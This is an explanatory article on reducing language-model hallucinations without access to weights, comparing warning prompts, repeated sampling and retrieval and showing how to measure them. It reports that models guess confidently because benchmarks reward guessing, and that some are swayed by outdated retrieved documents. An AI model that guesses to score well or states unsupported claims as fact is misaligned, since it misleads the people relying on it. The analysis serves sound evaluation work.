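# Reducing LLM hallucinations without access to weights or logits: prompting, majority voting and retrieval compared

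## What can be changed when only inputs and outputs are available

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a short word or part of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs and answer questions on almost any subject fluently, whether or not the answer is right. A hallucination is a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know.

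The definition covers both false and unsupported claims because an answer can be checked against the world or against the evidence at hand, which is often a text that the user supplied. If a summary adds a detail that the document lacks, that detail is a hallucination even if it is true.

The words "presented as fact" exclude abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer, such as "I don't know". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed agreed that hallucination differs from expressed uncertainty. The definition affects how one interprets almost any experiment on hallucination. A change that turns wrong answers into abstentions reduces hallucinations under the definition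 used here, but doesn't improve a score that only separates right answers from all other replies.

### What black-box access rules out

Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read sampled outputs, with no view of weights, internal activations or token probabilities (logits). "Sampled" needs a word of explanation. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The user sees the draw and never the odds. Anyone typing into a chatbot is in this position, and so are many companies that build products on someone else's model. It puts four families of remedy out of reach:

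- Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples and alters the weights.
- Changes to decoding, the rule that picks the next token from the probabilities. (Some services do offer a "temperature" setting that makes the draws more or less random. That is one more input, and it gives no control over the rule itself.)
- Probes of activations: small classifiers that read the model's internal numbers and try to recognise a false statement as it forms.
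- Token-probability thresholds, which withhold an answer when the model gave its own words a low probability.

A user who sees only text is at the greatest disadvantage with errors that no rewording of the question would correct. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and found that signals from inside the model were more informative about these errors than anything in its output.

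### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They argue that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if every sentence in that text were true, though errors in the text also contribute.

The lower bound on generated errors rests on the claim that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that assigns a probability to every plausible statement can be used as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, and as an error otherwise. If this classifier is often wrong, the model must be putting substantial probability on false statements, and it will therefore generate them. The rate of generated errors is at least about twice the classifier's misclassification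 rate. The bound is useful when wrong alternatives far outnumber right ones (each birthday has 364 wrong dates) and when the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

The model will then make errors on whatever is hard to classify. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model learns it and rarely makes mistakes. But knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out another person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

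For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a more concrete lower bound on the hallucination rate, roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember every fact it saw once, but the bound still applies because the fraction estimates how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that many more remain unseen, and a training set with many birthdays that appear once likewise implies that many other people's birthdays are missing. When asked for one of the missing birthdays, a calibrated model names a date about as often as its training text would have, and the date is nearly always wrong.

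The 20% floor applies to a calibrated, pretrained model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would predict text very badly, and later training can move a model some way in that direction. Adding abstentions to the pretraining text does not remove the bound. The bound also does not cover facts that recur constantly, such as country capitals, which almost never appear just once and which models rarely get wrong.

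The bound also misses errors that come from a model being badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting letters, which is awkward for a system that receives text as tokens. They tentatively put invented references in the same group. Most publications appear in many places, so counting facts that appear only once would predict few errors, yet fabricated references became notorious.

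The second stage is evaluation. Later training is supposed to remove falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the many that survive to how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

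This half of the account is weaker than the first. The pretraining bound is a theorem. It is also provable that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but the paper does not measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from developers chasing such scores. Three of its four authors work or worked at OpenAI, so they are at least well placed to know what developers optimise.

Rewording a prompt cannot make a model recall a fact it never learned. It might reduce guessing, though. If a model guesses because it answers as if it were taking an exam, the prompt can at least tell it how its answers will be scored.

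### How the problem has changed

Much of what people believe about hallucination dates from 2023, and some of it is outdated. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called it expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

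In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that fabricated citations had become rare, though some other models still produce them.

The published literature looks much worse. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. The two results are compatible because papers from 2025 relied on models from that year or earlier, and many authors do not use the best model available. A drop in non-existent references from the newest models will take time to reach the published record, and it does not protect anyone using an older or smaller model.

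Some of the remaining hallucinations are now unsupported claims instead of false ones. Tay, who heads data services at a university library, checked 100 references from academic search tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Such tools almost never invent a reference, but they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. This error is harder to spot because the link works.

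The decline in hallucinations fits the theory rather well. Letter-counting errors and invented references, which Kalai and colleagues attributed to poor models, have disappeared. Hallucinations in niche domains, where one-off facts are common, have only become less common. This evidence is limited because newer models may also abstain more often, and a falling hallucination rate doesn't distinguish better knowledge from more caution. Still, errors about obscure subjects are the most likely to remain.

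### Four sources of error

Without access to the model's internals, a user has to infer why an answer is wrong. They can ask again, look up the date of the fact, and compare the answer with any text they supplied. These checks can distinguish four sources of error, at least roughly.

A scattered error is a wrong answer that changes from one sample to the next. Such errors can occur on closed-book questions, which the model must answer only from what it learned in training. For example, a model asked five times for the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary may give five different dates.

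A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in most samples. For example, if a model receives "SPELL" as tokens rather than individual letters and reports three Ls, it is likely to give the same count on the next attempt because it receives the same tokens. Random sampling often changes the wording of a reply without changing the outcome. When Kim and colleagues varied the sampling settings on Llama models, the exact wording of the replies matched only 34% of the time, but the label they gave the outcome (correct, uncertain, or one of two kinds of error) agreed 85% of the time.

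Kim and colleagues use a different test to define two kinds of error. They vary the phrasing, instruction and sampling settings, and check whether any combination produces the right answer. If one does, the error is a "semantic illusion"; if none does, it is a "confabulation". The first term comes from an old puzzle in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say "two", though they know it was Noah. A stable error can be either kind, because an answer that never changes under one wording may change under another. The methods they tested worked far better on semantic illusions, and confabulations were the hardest to fix even when outside knowledge was supplied.

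The third source is missing or outdated knowledge, where the fact was never in the training data or has changed since. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on reversals, cases in which the accepted answer had changed. All twelve scored at or near the maximum on long-settled reversals, but on recent ones GPT-4o fell to 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 to 87%. The gap was statistically significant for ten of the twelve, though some of the recent questions may have been harder.

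The last source is misreading a supplied text, when the right answer is in the prompt but the model returns something else. In *When Context Changes* (2026), the prompt contained a record that was updated several times, and models had to give its final state. They sometimes returned a value marked as obsolete in the text. Mentioning the old value closer to the question, while keeping the rest of the record fixed, raised the rate of such answers by about 6 to 7 percentage points.

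These labels overlap. "Scattered" and "stable" describe whether an error changes when the question is repeated, while "missing knowledge" and "misreading" describe its cause. If a birthday is missing from the model's knowledge, its answer can be a different date each time or the same wrong date every time.

### Three things a user can change

A user with black-box access can still change the instruction (prompting), the number of times they ask the question (majority voting), and the text supplied with the question (retrieval).

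A warning prompt is an instruction meant to reduce false statements. It can be as vague as "do not hallucinate" or as exact as a stated penalty, which is a scoring rule in the prompt that assigns points to a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The warning affects whether the model answers. If the model lacks the fact needed to answer a question, the warning can at best turn a guess into an abstention. It may also make the model abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly.

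The user can ask the same question several times and either return the most frequent answer (a majority vote) or abstain when the answers disagree (an agreement check). This sampling doesn't change what the model knows, but it shows how much the answers vary, which partly makes up for the lack of access to token probabilities. Neither method can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the answers agree just as they would if they were correct.

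In retrieval augmentation (RAG), the user, or a program acting for the user, finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt so that the model answers from them. The aim is a grounded answer, meaning one that the supplied or cited text supports. Of the three methods, only RAG can supply a fact that the model never learned. However, the model may misread a document, and the document itself may be wrong. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly with no documents. Given a single outdated document, it abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers that it had previously got right.

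## Measuring errors before and after a change

Prompting, majority voting and retrieval can each make a model's answers worse, and a few spot checks will usually miss this. To find out whether a change helped, a user has to test the model with and without it on the same set of questions with known answers.

### Setting up the test

The questions should resemble the ones the model will face in practice, since a model that rarely errs on country capitals may still err often on a company's product codes. Past queries are the best source if someone can establish the right answer to each. Some questions should be ones the model probably can't answer, to test when it abstains. Writing down the correct answers before reading any responses also helps, because a fluent wrong answer can sway a grader who hasn't looked up the fact.

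Answer keys contain mistakes too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, revised its factual knowledge benchmark in October and had to fix ambiguous and incorrect questions.

The tester then grades each response as right, wrong or abstained. Hedged answers such as "I would guess 1932" fit none of these grades well, which is why Kalai and colleagues call their own three-way grading deliberately simple. A tester can add a fourth grade for hedged answers or instruct the model to either answer or abstain, as long as the same rule applies before and after the change.

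Everything else should stay fixed, including the model and its reasoning effort, a setting on many recent models that controls how much work they do before answering. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at the maximum on Artificial Analysis' overall index of nine tests. Anyone who rewrites the prompt and raises the effort together can't know which change reduced the errors. Companies also update the models behind their services, so it is safer to run the old and new prompts on the same day than to compare today's results with last month's.

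Answers from before and after the change should be compared question by question. Suppose a new prompt reduces the number of wrong answers on 200 questions from 40 to 30. If 12 questions improved and two got worse, luck is an unlikely explanation, because 14 coin flips split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time. If 24 improved and 14 got worse, the net gain is still ten questions, but 38 coin flips split at least that unevenly about 14% of the time. Kalai and colleagues used a more general version of this check. They randomly swapped the "before" and "after" labels within each question and counted how often the shuffled data showed a difference at least as large as the real one.

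A user who keeps rewriting a prompt and testing it on the same 200 questions will eventually find a wording that suits those questions but may not work as well on others. Setting some questions aside for a final test guards against this.

### Accuracy, coverage and the penalised score

The three grades are enough to calculate four measures. Let R, W and A be the shares of all questions that the model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer, so that R + W + A = 1.

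- Accuracy is R.
- Coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer, is R + W.
- The error rate among answers given is W / (R + W).
- The penalised score is R − L × W. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points.

The user has to choose the penalty L, which measures how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

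Once L is fixed, it determines when answering is worthwhile. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is p − L(1 − p), while an abstention scores 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. With L = 1, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and t = 1/2, so the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold is 3/4 with L = 3 and 9/10 with L = 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

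A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Three-quarters credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because the two scales differ only in where zero lies and how large a point is.

### How the measure changes the verdict

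Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows how much the result depends on the measure. They used SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions, one of which asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice-president. Another model grades each response as correct, incorrect or no answer. The first three rows below are the paper's results, and the rest are calculated from them using the definitions above.

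| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Abstentions | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Coverage | 97.4% | 36.8% |
| Error rate among answers given | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 9 | −670.6 | −171.2 |

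o4-mini has higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini does better on every measure that counts wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a twelfth of the credit for a right one. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both models at all three penalties.

The researchers then repeated the test, this time telling the models in the prompt that only right answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The older o4-mini had led in the first test because it guessed more often. But GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were mostly wrong, adding about 6 right answers and about 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

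Many news stories about hallucination use a different measure, the "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it is the share the model answered wrongly, or W / (W + A) in the notation above. The company uses it to measure how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet Astra's accuracy on the same benchmark was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's.

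If a model with a rate of 59% got half the questions right, it would be wrong on about 30% of all questions. About 37% of the answers it gave would be wrong, not 59%.

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate can also go up when a model improves. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%. If retrieved documents let it correctly answer 20 of the questions on which it had abstained, and it still gives the same 30 wrong answers, the rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. The error rate among answers given, however, falls from 43% to 33%. AA-Omniscience's rate is useful for comparing how cautious models are, but it is a poor way to judge retrieval, whose purpose is to supply missing facts.

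### Whether the abstentions fall on the right questions

A fall in wrong answers alone is weak evidence that a warning works, because a prompt that made a model refuse a random half of the questions would halve its wrong answers and its right ones. The warning should make the model abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, but an abstention alone doesn't show what the model would have answered.

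*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a two-stage test. The model may first answer or abstain. If it abstains, a second prompt forces it to give its best guess, and the tester grades that guess too, so every question has a graded answer. The researchers ran the test mainly on PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards little-known subjects, where models have many gaps in their knowledge. All the questions have verifiable answers, so an abstention reflects the model's ignorance rather than a flaw in the question.

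The test yields two shares. The share of errors withheld is the number of wrong forced guesses divided by all wrong answers from both stages. The share of right answers kept is the number of right answers offered in the first stage divided by all right answers from both stages. The sum of the two shares minus 1, called Youden's J, measures how well the model withholds errors while keeping right answers. It equals 1 if the model withholds every error and keeps every right answer. It is around 0 if the model abstains at random, because the model then withholds errors and right answers at about the same rate. A negative value means the model is more likely to withhold a right answer than a wrong one.

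The two SimpleQA runs with GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this calculation. The model was wrong on 76.7% of questions and right on 21.8% when told to guess, compared with 20.8% wrong and 16.0% right when free to abstain. It therefore withheld about 73% of its errors and kept about 73% of its right answers, for a J of about 0.46. This is an estimate because it compares totals from two separate runs rather than tracking individual questions. Still, the abstentions were far from random, even though the model was wrong more often than right when it answered.

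J is a limited guide to which prompt to use. It weights the two shares equally, whereas a user who sets L at 9 would give up many right answers to avoid a few more wrong ones. The penalised score reflects that preference, and J helps to explain why the score changed. The forced guess is also a single sample from a different prompt, and the model might have given another answer if it had answered at first.

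### Grading long answers

A single right-or-wrong grade works for a short answer, such as a birthday, but not for a biography. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" would be graded wrong because her second prize was in chemistry. Its other three claims are true, but a model that got all four wrong would receive the same grade.

Claim-by-claim grading solves this by splitting the answer into statements about the birthplace, the year, the number of prizes and the field, which a grader can check separately. The grader skips opinions and filler and marks each remaining claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. If the user supplied a document, the grader checks the claims against it. If the answer cites sources, the grader checks that each source exists and supports the claim attached to it.

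The resulting share of supported claims has the same weakness as the error rate among answers given, because a model can improve it by saying less. An answer with three safe claims scores 100%, while one with 18 right claims and two wrong ones scores 90% but may be much more useful. Reporting the number of supported claims per answer alongside the share shows whether the model is saying less, as coverage does for short answers. The tester also needs a fixed rule for splitting sentences into claims, since splitting the correct parts of an answer more finely raises its score.

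Checking every claim by hand is slow, so most testers use another model as the grader. Model graders can be about as reliable as people on well-defined items. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, a model grader matched the majority of three human graders on about 90% of the items sampled, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Long answers are harder to grade, and Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes pass wrong ones, even in mathematics.

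Ten per cent disagreement is enough to distort a comparison. If a grader marks one in ten right answers as wrong and one in ten wrong answers as right, a change that cuts the true error rate from 20% to 10% will cut the measured rate from 26% to 18%, a drop of less than a third instead of a half. At a true error rate of 5%, most of the answers that this grader marks as wrong are right.

A worse problem arises if the change affects the grader as well as the answers. A prompt that makes responses longer or more confident might raise the score only because the grader is more lenient with such text. Evaluators can address this by grading a random sample from both versions by hand, without knowing which version each response came from, and comparing the grader's mistakes on the two.

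### Why one run per question misleads

The model samples its tokens at random, so a grade from one run depends partly on chance. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded by hand the repeated responses to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently.

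Some of that variation over ten weeks may come from updates to the chatbots rather than random sampling. Either source can mislead someone testing a prompt. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, then 32% of the time one of two runs will be right and the other wrong, even with the same prompt. A tester who runs each version once may mistake some of these differences for effects of the new prompt.

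*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that models within two points of each other on a single try were as much as 12 points apart on consistency. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, some with images, in families of four closely related versions, and tested 18 models on them repeatedly. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for families in which a model was consistently right, across repeated tries and related versions, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

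These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are on ordinary factual questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But a similar pattern appeared in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images with three tries per task. Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed much more in how many they solved on all three tries.

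### Ten samples to separate scattered from stable errors

Repeated runs make the average steadier and also show, for each question, how often the model is right and whether its wrong answers agree. For a given model, how often it gets a question right seems fairly stable. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and split them at random into two halves. Across six benchmarks, the two halves ranked the questions by share correct in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.85 or higher.

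Fifty samples per question is impractical for most users, but ten are enough for a useful diagnosis. Each sample needs a new conversation, because a model is likely to repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context. The tester then groups the answers by meaning, so that "4 March" and "March 4th" count as one, and looks at how the answers are spread across the groups.

| Ten answers to one question | Diagnosis |
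|---|---|
| Right seven times, with three different wrong answers | Scattered error; the right answer is the most frequent |
| Ten different wrong answers | Scattered error; the model probably lacks the fact |
| The same wrong answer nine times, right once | Stable error |
| Right five times, the same wrong answer five times | Unclear; take more samples |

The first two rows both show scattered errors, but returning the most frequent answer would correct only the first. In the second, disagreement between the samples is a reason to abstain, but the third has no such disagreement to signal the error.

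Ten samples reliably identify clear cases. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer will appear in at least six of ten samples about 97% of the time. If it gives the answer half the time, the chance is 38%, so questions near the boundary can easily get a different diagnosis when sampled again. Rare errors are easy to miss because ten samples will contain no instance of an error that occurs in one response out of ten about 35% of the time.

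Testing two versions of a prompt on 200 questions, with ten samples per question for each version, produces 4,000 responses to grade. One way to save money is to take three samples of every question and continue to ten only where at least one is wrong. This finds nearly all the stable errors but misses about half of the questions that the model gets wrong 20% of the time. Extra samples don't replace extra questions, because ten answers about one birthday reveal little about how the model handles other birthdays.

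A model may repeat an error for only one wording of a question, so it is worth taking another ten samples with the question rephrased before concluding that the model can't answer it. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer ten times out of ten, the answer key is sometimes mistaken, so it is also worth looking up the fact again.

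## Writing an instruction that makes the model guess less

A warning prompt changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens but can't add facts. This change affects whether a reply opens with a date or with "I don't know", and most of what the prompt can achieve comes from that opening choice. The prompt can also add something to the reply that the user can act on, such as a confidence figure.

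| Kind of warning prompt | Sample wording | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | "Do not hallucinate." | How readily the model guesses, if training has tied these words to that behaviour |
| Permission to abstain | "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'." | Whether an abstention counts as an acceptable reply |
| Request for confidence | "Give your confidence as a number between 0 and 1." | Nothing in the answer itself, perhaps, but the user gets a figure to filter on |
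| Stated penalty or reward | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and 'I don't know' earns 0.4." | How sure the model has to be before it answers |
| Principles of honest assertion | "Do not make assumptions without evidence." | How much support a claim needs before the model presents it as fact |

### Whether "do not hallucinate" can work

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, first thought that merely telling a model not to hallucinate was silly, but he changed his mind. The warning sounds silly because a model that could recognise its own false statements would hardly need it. His post *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (yoavg, 2024) argues that a model needs two things to follow any instruction.

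One requirement is that the model can do the task. Here, recalling a fact and making one up must be different processes inside the model, and the model must be able to favour recall. Goldberg thinks this is plausible because probes of a model's activations can detect false statements or unanswerable questions. If a probe can find such a signal, the model's later layers might use it too.

The model must also link the words to the behaviour, and Goldberg considers this link easy to create. In preference fine-tuning, developers train a model towards the better of two responses to the same prompt. If some of those prompts contain "don't hallucinate" and the better response contains nothing made up, the model can learn what the phrase asks for. It might also learn to make its output less random when a prompt contains the phrase, which would help with scattered errors on questions where the right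 answer is already the most likely one.

Goldberg's argument shows only that the warning could work. He presumes, without offering evidence, that developers of recent commercial models trained on such prompts. He also wonders why, if models can hallucinate less on request, developers don't train them to do so all the time. One reason, going by Kalai and colleagues' account of benchmarks, may be that a model that always held back its guesses would lose points on most of them.

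*Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, a post for software developers, compares phrases like "You do not hallucinate" to a magic spell and concludes that the prompt "does nothing". A reply under Goldberg's post objects that a program that only manipulates symbols can't tell which of the worlds its symbols might describe is the real one. This objection seems too broad, because a model can guess less without checking the world. It only needs some internal sign that it is guessing, and experiments on abstention show that many models have one. In other replies, one developer reports using the warning "with much success", especially on larger models, while another suspects that the word "hallucinate" makes matters worse.

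Controlled tests of a bare "do not hallucinate" warning on current models are hard to find. In the closest experiment, Zong and colleagues added the principle "Always tell the truth", with a note against lying and deceiving, to a prompt that already asked for confidence and stated a scoring rule. GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 41.8% to 37.9%. The principle contains no more of a decision rule than "do not hallucinate" does, so a vague exhortation can have some effect, though it may have none without the rest of the prompt. The warning is easy to include, but it isn't reliable enough to count on without a before-and-after test.

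### The I-CALM experiment

Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompt puts five principles in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message: tell the truth, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for your words, and honour reason and clarity. The user's message then sets a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and asks for a confidence figure between 0 and 1.

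Both stages of the researchers' test fit in that one message, because a model that says "I don't know" must add its best guess in the same reply. In a real product, the user wouldn't see the guess.

The researchers compared I-CALM with three simpler methods on PopQA's 14,267 questions. The plain prompt only asks for an answer. The permission prompt adds that the model should say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. For the confidence cut-off, the model states its confidence without being given a scoring rule or principles, and the researchers keep the same number of answers as I-CALM gave, choosing the most confident. The last column gives Youden's J, where 0 means the model abstains at random and 1 means it abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong.

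| Model and method | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain prompt | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain prompt | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.31 |
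| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain prompt | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.49 |

The paper's main result is that I-CALM improves J by an average of 28.7% over the confidence cut-off. J rose by 78% on Llama-3-8B and 16% on Gemini, but fell by 8% on GPT-5 mini. Most of the advantage therefore comes from Llama-3-8B, a small model released in 2024. On the other two models, asking for a confidence figure and discarding the answers with low confidence would work about as well.

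The choice between I-CALM and plain permission depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 36 right and 20 wrong answers with I-CALM, compared with 23 right and 6 wrong with permission. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, both prompts score about 16. If it loses more, the cruder permission prompt scores higher, although its J is lower.

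These prompts did not make GPT-5 mini more knowledgeable. When its best guesses are counted as answers, it was wrong on 55.0% of all questions with I-CALM and 55.5% when the principles were removed from the prompt. Compared with the plain prompt, I-CALM reduced wrong answers from about 52 to about 20 per 100 questions, mostly by replacing them with abstentions. It also reduced right answers by about nine per 100 questions.

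Sorting answers in this way helps little when a model knows almost nothing about the subject. Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and it got 87.3% of its answers wrong with the plain prompt. With I-CALM it abstained on about a quarter of the questions and still got 87.1% of the rest wrong. The confidence cut-off reduced this only to 84.6%. With permission to abstain, the model answered only 16% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were still wrong.

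These results also depend on the settings. Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort, and with the plain prompt it answered every SimpleQA-Verified question. In Kalai and colleagues' test on the original SimpleQA, the same model declined 63% of the questions with no warning in the prompt. The difference may come from the reasoning effort or from Zong and colleagues' reply template, which required every response to open with "Answer:". A compulsory answer field may cancel the effect of a warning elsewhere in the prompt, so it is worth checking the template for one before adding more warnings.

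### Permission to say "I don't know"

*Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use Claude, lists allowing the model to admit uncertainty as its first basic strategy and says this can "drastically reduce false information". GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA fit that description, but the same permission led Llama-3-8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions, or about 30 out of 14,267.

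The error rate among answers given fell from 68% to 12%, which would look like a success to someone who tracked only that figure. With so few answers, the 12% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The two-stage format may be partly to blame. It lets a model say "I don't know" and still guess straight afterwards, and a small model may fill in every field in the template. The model might behave differently without the "best guess" field.

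Permission to abstain can also do very little. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* describes a small test of nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. One system prompt specified only the answer format, and the other added that the model could leave the answer blank if it didn't know. Another model graded the responses. With the added sentence, the models abstained on 17.4% of the questions they had answered wrongly and 9.5% of those they had answered correctly. The difference, about 0.08, is the J of the added sentence. It is reliably above zero, but more than four-fifths of the errors remained.

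Results in that test varied a lot between models. Llama-405B and Qwen-72B, which were also the most accurate at the start, were the most selective about which answers they withheld. OpenAI's open GPT-oss models showed no clear sign of selectivity. A permission prompt's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even within the same family. Llama-405B was the most selective model in the test, but the 8B Llama model stopped answering PopQA almost entirely.

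### Asking for a confidence figure

A stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, not a reading of its token probabilities. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o mini on PopQA, Zong and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.54 between stated confidence and the average probability of the answer's tokens. For users who can't see those probabilities, stated confidence is a rough substitute.

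A model's stated confidence is often badly wrong if taken literally. To measure the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps. GPT-4o mini's gap on PopQA was about 40 percentage points. Its stated confidence was between 0.9 and 1 for most answers, including many wrong ones. GPT-5 mini's gap was about 20 points when the prompt asked for confidence alone and 15 with I-CALM. Llama-3-8B's gap on SimpleQA-Verified was 92 points, because its stated confidence was close to 100% while 93% of its answers were wrong.

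Neither rewording the request nor changing the scale helped. GPT-4o mini had almost the same gap across four versions of the prompt, and across scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100 and percentages. The I-CALM prompt asks for four decimal places, but 0.8765 from such a model is no more trustworthy than "about 0.9".

The confidence cut-off still worked because it only needs answers with higher stated confidence to be right more often, generally. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it writes 0.95 and 40% of the time when it writes 0.85. Both figures are inflated, but discarding every answer below 0.9 would still remove more wrong answers than right ones.

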